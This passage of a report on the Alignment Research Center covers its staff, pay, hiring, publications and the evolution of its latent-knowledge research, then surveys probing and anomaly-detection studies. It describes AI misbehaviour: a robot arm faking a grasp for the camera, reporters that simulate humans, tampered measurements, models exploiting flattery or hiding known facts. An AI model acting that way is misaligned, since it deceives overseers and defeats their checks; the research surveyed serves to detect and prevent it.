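Four permanent members is fewer than one would expect from ARC's tax returns. Xu was already there when ARC hired two theory staff in 2023 and three full-time researchers in 2024. Matolcsi left in January 2025, and at least one other person had probably left too. In 2021 Christiano had guessed at two possible growth rates for the theory team. Even at the slower one, the team would have grown from two people in early 2022, Christiano and Xu, to about six by the spring of 2025.

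In 2024 ARC also spent $356,622 on technical work by 82 contractors outside the United States, 56 of them in Europe. Most of the 82 probably worked for the evaluations team, which had relied on contractors since 2022.

### Pay and the board

ARC's job page lists salaries of $150,000 to $400,000 for most researchers. Xu earned $365,792 in 2022, more than half of ARC's wage bill that year. In 2023 Hilton earned $298,652 and Barnes $224,576, according to Lucidodata's *Alignment Research Center*. ARC paid Hilton $328,284 in 2024, about 10 per cent more, although it reported that he got no rise when he was promoted from researcher to head of the organisation.

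Five people served as directors at some point in 2024: Hilton, Christiano, Daniel Dewey, Benjamin Hoskin and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley. By the time of the return, ARC had three voting directors, two of them independent. Christiano had become a mostly nominal director, averaging 15 minutes a week.

### How ARC recruits

ARC ran a hiring round for theorists in 2023, paused it in January 2024, and paused hiring again in April 2025. ARC gave no reason on its job page for the second pause. Money may have been one reason, given what ARC had left after the split, but a team of four also has little time to train newcomers.

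People usually join ARC through a trial visit. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, whose author spent two weeks there in late 2025, describes a ten-week stay as a visiting researcher, followed by a permanent job if both sides are happy. On its job page, ARC says visits can last one to three months and predicts that between a third and a half of visitors will join full-time. ARC made five hires and had roughly thirteen visitors in 2023 and 2024, which is consistent with that prediction, though the returns do not show how many of the hires had been visitors. ARC also offers permanent jobs directly, but expects to do so only for people with a clear research record.

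Candidates on the theoretical side take a three-hour test of math and computer science puzzles at home, have a half-hour non-technical conversation, and then spend a day interviewing at the office. ARC was still developing a separate process for people with more machine learning experience. It does not require previous work on alignment, because it thinks its research has reached concrete problems that mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists can work on directly.

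Personal contact also helps. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* is by a visitor whom Winer met at a workshop on AI and physics and invited to Berkeley over dinner. ARC gave him small research problems that suited his background. He compared ARC to a university computer science group, with individual projects, regular meetings and a lot of arguing about combinatorics at a whiteboard. According to ARC, a typical researcher works alone most of the time and with colleagues about a quarter of the time.

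ARC also finds people through MATS. Its mentors meet each participant for at least an hour a week, and often for two or three. Most of the projects are theoretical, such as designing an algorithm that estimates a network's average output or finding a case where an existing proposal fails. ARC wants people with a strong background in mathematics, physics or computer science who might be interested in joining it full-time by September 2027.

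ARC had mostly looked for researchers until August 2026, when it sought an automation lead and a chief of staff. A chief of staff would be an unusual expense for so small a team, so Christiano probably did expect rapid growth.

### The office

ARC works in Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley where fifteen to twenty AI safety organisations have desks, common rooms and free meals. Redwood Research and METR, formerly ARC's evaluations team, work there too. ARC reported sharing premises and paid staff with Redwood as early as its first year.

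ARC shared an office and spent $395,119 on premises in 2024, up from $6,289 in 2021. The 2024 figure includes the evaluations team's months in the office. ARC also received donated services and use of facilities worth $455,279 that year, which its reported revenue and spending do not include.

### Counting papers and posts

A complete list of ARC's papers and posts by year is missing from these records. However, ARC describes its main work on each return, which gives a rough minimum for the theory team:

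- 2021: one report, on eliciting latent knowledge.
- 2022: one paper, on the presumption of independence, and four posts about the same approach.
- 2023: no paper, but a contest on matrix completion and some small experiments.
- 2024: at least three papers, on rare outputs, backdoors and heuristic estimators, and an overview of the research programme.

These totals leave out minor posts, such as the two about the matrix completion contest, and they depend on what ARC chose to report to the tax authority. The papers on rare outputs and backdoors both came out in 2024, but the conferences that accepted them took place in 2025, so counting by conference date would move both papers into a year when ARC had four permanent staff.

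ARC published little for most of its history, and its output rose after the evaluations team left. Three papers in 2024 is respectable for a team of this size, but some of that year's papers were based on earlier work, so the split does not explain all of the increase. The team spent 2023 usefully, working on the heuristic estimator. Publication counts also leave out nearly all the ideas that ARC tries and rejects on paper.

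## Did the changes at ARC alter its work on latent knowledge?

In 2022, ARC's theory team gave up on training an honest reporter directly and started trying to explain neural networks. The evaluations team left at the end of 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, so neither departure can have caused this. But the evaluations team started that same year, and ARC changed course again in 2025, while Christiano was in government. Either change could have come from the research, from other work taking attention, or from having too few researchers to follow more than one line at a time.

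| Date | Changes at ARC | Work on latent knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Christiano and Xu are the only research staff | The ELK report names examining the reasons for consistency as the leading idea |
| 2022 | The evaluations team starts | ARC moves almost entirely to that idea and publishes it in November |
| June 2023 | The theory team has three permanent members | Heuristic arguments have been the main focus for about a year |
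| December 2023 | The evaluations team becomes METR | ARC still presents heuristic arguments as a way to detect abnormal behaviour |
| April 2024 | Christiano leaves for government | Papers on backdoors and rare outputs follow that year |
| Early 2025 | Hilton leads a permanent staff of four | The matching sampling principle takes shape |
| August 2026 | Christiano returns | ARC keeps the same plan |

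### Why ARC changed course in 2022

ARC had chosen its next step before it had an evaluations team. The ELK report already included the idea of examining why a reporter's answers are consistent, and the contest that winter produced nothing that ARC preferred. According to ARC's June 2023 notice *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, the theory team had been working mostly on heuristic arguments "for the last year or so", which puts the shift at around the middle of 2022. Barnes advertised for a researcher and an engineer on LessWrong that September. Her evaluations project may have slowed the theory work, but it was not the source of the idea.

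The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life*, a post from the same period, gives a reason for one of the changes and works through the new approach on a small example. In the example, scientists watch a Game of Life grid through two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1 per cent of time steps. If the sensors were unrelated, A would fire and B would fire exactly 100 steps later about 0.0001 per cent of the time, but this happens 0.01 per cent of the time, a hundred times as often. The scientists suspect that something travels from A to B, and they have trained a model that reproduces the pattern. They do not know that the object is a glider, a group of five live cells that moves diagonally.

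A heuristic argument about the model starts from the assumption that every cell is independent, which predicts no link between the sensors. The next step is to look for a chain of events that would create one. The five cells of a glider have about a 0.004 per cent chance of appearing at any given place at the start. The space ahead of the glider is probably empty, in which case the rules carry it past A and, 100 steps later, past B. This predicts the pattern about 0.004 per cent of the time, which is a crude estimate but 40 times what chance alone would give. To decide whether a new case involves a glider, one checks whether these events happened in it.

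Other events can occasionally produce the same readings. ARC imagined that gliders explain 99.99 per cent of the link between the sensors and that another pattern, the acorn, explains the rest. In the ELK report, ARC had hoped to pick out gliders by looking for the simplest explanation that covered most cases, which would leave out acorns. ARC still thought this worked better than its other ways of favouring an honest reporter, but it stopped concentrating on the method because it did not think it would always work. It turned to the test in Christiano's post, which would flag an acorn as suspicious because gliders alone explain nearly all the normal cases.

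The new test could fail if someone split an explanation in two according to an irrelevant detail, such as whether cell 33004 is on, and threw away the half that covers the new case. If the detail is rare, the other half still explains nearly all the normal cases, so every new case looks suspicious. ARC hoped to prevent this by starting from a single explanation and only allowing people to remove parts of it. It thought this was plausible but had not shown that it would work.

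Counterexamples did drive the change of 2022. But ARC's method rejects a proposal as soon as someone describes a case that breaks it, and a precise proposal is easier to break than a vague one. The penalties on complexity and computing time were precise enough for people to describe cases where they failed. Nobody had defined a "reason" in a neural network, so nobody could build a clear counterexample to examining reasons. Examining reasons may still have been the right idea to pursue, but the lack of a counterexample was weaker evidence for it than it seemed.

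### Did the evaluations team take effort away?

The evaluations project had little contact with the theory work, so if it hindered the theorists, it did so mostly by taking up Christiano's time. In June 2023 the theory team had three permanent researchers, Christiano, Xu and Hilton, and up to three temporary members. Christiano was also running the whole organisation and managing Barnes.

That autumn Christiano was doing both kinds of work. In the notes to a podcast interview, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Patel described him as leading the push to get AI companies to adopt responsible scaling policies and researching a new proof system that might explain how models behave. ARC's accounts divide its research by problem and do not show how much of his time went to the evaluations team.

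The theory team's direction stayed the same when the evaluators left. On 9 December 2023, five days after METR took its name, *Heuristic Arguments* (Neyman, 2023) presented the theory work as an approach to detecting abnormal behaviour in models. It opens with a robot arm that OpenAI researchers had tried to train to grasp a ball. The arm learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. This is a real, very simple version of the diamond problem, because the people judging the arm could see only what the camera showed.

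If the evaluations team had been holding the theorists back, the theorists' work should have sped up after that team left. ARC's output did rise in 2024, though partly because of earlier work. Christiano also left for the government four months after the split, so the theory team had little chance to benefit from more of his time.

### Christiano's absence and the turn to sampling

ARC's second change of direction did come during Christiano's absence. Winer wrote for ARC in June 2026 that the new phase had begun about 15 months earlier, or around March 2025. By then Hilton had been running the research for almost a year.

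Winer attributes the change to research progress. The matching sampling principle gave ARC many concrete technical problems, and solving some of them made the larger plan clearer, which led to more progress. He also says the principle descends from heuristic estimation, which Christiano had worked on from the start.

*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* describes the daily work there in late 2025 as "astonishingly concrete". The visitor had known ARC mainly for ELK, which made sense to him as philosophy, but he had trouble imagining experiments on current models that would test it. A problem that a visiting physicist can start on within days is easier to make progress on than one that nobody can state exactly, and this probably did more to move ARC towards sampling than the change of director did.

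Christiano's actions on his return support this. He kept the plan, and in *Returning to ARC* he boldly stated its central conjecture. He wrote that ARC believes that, for all problems, estimates based on analysis improve in accuracy faster than the best method based on testing. He would hardly have done this if he thought Hilton's team had gone off course, but he is not a neutral judge, since he was also recruiting for the plan.

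Christiano's absence probably hurt one neglected part of the work, the question of what to align a model to. Winer thought that productive work on this question required a strong understanding of ARC's methods and at least a decent understanding of the alignment field, and that few people had both. Christiano has both, but he did not work on ARC's research for more than two years.

### One line at a time

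ARC's size better explains why it left out other work than why it chose the problems it did. In a June 2026 copy of its home page, ARC still said it expected to work on similar theoretical problems until it became more pessimistic about solving them or grew enough to branch out. It had grown very little by then.

In late 2022 the team divided its time among defining explanations, using them and finding them, but all three problems belonged to a single plan. ARC's public accounts from that time don't mention anyone still working on better training data or on penalties for dishonest reporters. With two or three people, ARC could not pursue a new idea and also continue the old ones. The researchers it hired in 2023 and 2024 joined the existing plan, so a somewhat larger ARC would probably have done more of the same work.

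Having a small staff also made problems that ARC could share with outsiders more attractive. Winer describes estimating the outputs of networks as easy to share, since one academic can extend the method to transformers while another applies it to a physics problem. Describing real inputs needed too much background to share in this way, and the question of what to align a model to was harder still. An institute that relies on visitors and outside academics will therefore tend to make most of its progress on estimation, whatever its longer-term aims.

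Recruitment pushed ARC in the same direction. In June 2023 it put more emphasis on strong theoretical backgrounds than in its previous hiring round, and people hired to solve mathematical problems are likely to look for more of them.

### What is left of ELK at ARC

ARC still gives ELK as the purpose of its research. On its home page in June 2026, it refers readers to the ELK report for its "broader research agenda" but describes its current work as trying to outperform random sampling.

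In the glider example, ARC's estimators are meant to work out how often B fires 100 steps after A, while solving ELK means determining whether a glider caused B to fire in a particular case. Anomaly detection alone does not fully settle this. Suppose a glider gun forms somewhere in the grid and sends a stream of gliders past both sensors. These are all real gliders, but the explanation assumes that gliders appear by chance at the start, so the test would flag them all as abnormal. ARC acknowledged that an anomaly detector could be useful but would not solve ELK, and that a lot depended on finding a way to identify the glider itself.

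ARC proposed using Christiano's idea for the camera and the pressure plate. Here it would pick out the latest event that made both sensors fire, which is the glider's flight, however the glider was formed. ARC applied the same idea to a well-known challenge in alignment, getting a very capable AI to put a real strawberry on a plate. People notice that a certain shape, a red colour, a green stem, seeds and a flavour tend to occur together, and a strawberry is whatever normally causes this. An action would count as putting a strawberry on the plate only if it produced all these observations through their normal cause, which would rule out a convincing fake. ARC was not sure the proposal would work, partly because it was unclear what it means for two readings to be correlated in a single case.

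Long before the evaluations team or Christiano left, his November 2022 post for the Alignment Research Center set this part of ELK aside until he and Xu knew how explanations would work. In a footnote to *Returning to ARC*, in August 2026, he wrote that explanations should help people define training goals by the causes of what they observe, but that ARC had not spent much time on this recently. He thought the bottleneck would probably be finding explanations at all. He gave much the same reason before the evaluations team left and after his own return, which is the best evidence that ARC chose the order of its work for research reasons.

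In the comments, Christiano told a reader that ARC would go from exactly defined computations to explaining events that people can observe and define without much trouble, and only then to things with no good definition, such as the presence of a diamond. He also described a possible halfway point: asking an estimator what people would find if they shut down all the AI systems and carried out a big investigation at the most damning moment. He thought reliable answers to such questions would achieve most of what people want, though they would be "far from bulletproof".

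Leaving the definition until last is reasonable, because a definition in terms of explanations is hard to test before anyone can produce an explanation. But without that definition, ARC could succeed at estimating rare failures and still not have solved ELK.

Winer would like to have anomaly detection partly because it might distinguish a world that looks good because it is good from one that looks good because someone hacked the cameras. He wants an AI to act on what its user would eventually judge to be good, without influencing that judgement, which is close to the problem ARC started with.

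### Latent knowledge outside ARC

Other researchers have mostly studied latent knowledge in a form they can test on existing models. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) published an early and influential method in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, within weeks of Christiano's post on anomaly detection. The method was meant to detect whether a language model represents a statement as true by reading its internal state, without using its answers or human labels.

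They turned each question into a pair of statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no", and recorded the model's internal state for each. They then trained a probe, a very small model that takes this state as input and gives the probability that the statement is true. Training penalized the probe if the two probabilities did not add up to 1, or if neither was close to 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a penalty of only 0.01. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 also add up to 1, but they give a penalty of 0.25 because neither is close to 0.

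Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was about 4 per cent more accurate on average than the models' own answers. It remained accurate even when the researchers prompted the models to give wrong answers. This was encouraging, because the models' internal states seemed to contain the right answer when the models gave a wrong one.

But many things other than truth also meet both conditions. Suppose every question includes the opinion of a character called Alice. A probe that gives "yes" a probability of 1 when Alice agrees and 0 when she disagrees has no penalty, even though it tracks only her opinion. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*. In their experiments, probes trained to meet these conditions sometimes tracked a character's opinion or a random word the researchers had added to the text.

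When Varma discussed the work on AXRP in April 2024, he started from the same concern as ARC, that people train systems to produce outputs that look good to them. The result also resembles ARC's argument about the two reporters. A probe that reports Alice's opinion is consistent because, like a human simulator, it describes what somebody believes. This supports the claim in the ELK report that consistency alone is not enough.

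Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) used some labelled examples in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They built 12 datasets to train models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question and to answer correctly otherwise. They scored each method on how well it separated true statements from false ones, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The models' own answers scored much lower when "Bob" appeared. The best probe recovered 89 per cent of this gap, and 75 per cent on questions harder than those it was trained on. A detector that looked for unusual internal activity scored 0.95 at distinguishing the models' untruthful from truthful behaviour.

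Later tests of anomaly detection were less encouraging. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* tested methods that use a network's internal mechanisms, and none consistently beat simpler ones that look only at its activations, the numbers inside it as it runs. Judging whole batches of cases together worked better than judging one case at a time. Johnston and colleagues' mixed results in 2025 fit this pattern. Their motive in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* was close to ARC's. A model may learn to exploit the effect of flattery on its supervisors when they do not notice it, so people need a warning sign that does not depend on knowing in advance what is wrong.

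Researchers at Redwood Research studied a problem closer to ARC's vault example. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four text datasets in which several measurements are supposed to show whether something happened. A detector has to distinguish cases where it did happen from cases where someone tampered with all the measurements. The researchers' techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance.

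In 2025 other researchers turned to models that hide what they know. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to use a particular fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user but would not admit to knowing the user's sex. Another AI system then tried to work out the hidden fact. One of the most effective methods was to write the beginning of the model's reply and let the model continue, which needs no access to its internal state.

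All of these experiments use facts that people can check, because the experimenters need to know the right answers to score a method. They also study particular models, and a method that works on most of them counts as progress. ARC, by contrast, wants a training method that works whatever a model has learned, including things that no person knows. A probe that recovers 75 per cent of a gap on harder questions is useful, but ARC's rule is to reject a method if there is a single plausible way for it to fail.

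Christiano had anticipated this difference. On the Alignment Research Center's website in 2022, he suggested test cases such as a small grid where a robot can either trap a robber or push diamond-coloured objects in front of the cameras. He expected these to be fairly easy cases of ELK, because in such small worlds there is very little reason to expect a human simulator to be easier to learn than a direct translator. Simply training a classifier on labelled examples should therefore work. He thought solving them by anomaly detection would be harder and more informative. On this view, the success of labelled probes on quirky models is welcome but unsurprising.

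Even the easier question is not settled. In August 2026 a reader of *Returning to ARC* described a very small test of a probe that learned whether one equation implies another, in which a computer checked the answers. The probe did well when the statements kept the same format, but its performance fell almost to chance when the format changed and the meaning stayed nearly the same. The reader concluded that the probe had become tied to one format and had not learned to translate the underlying facts.
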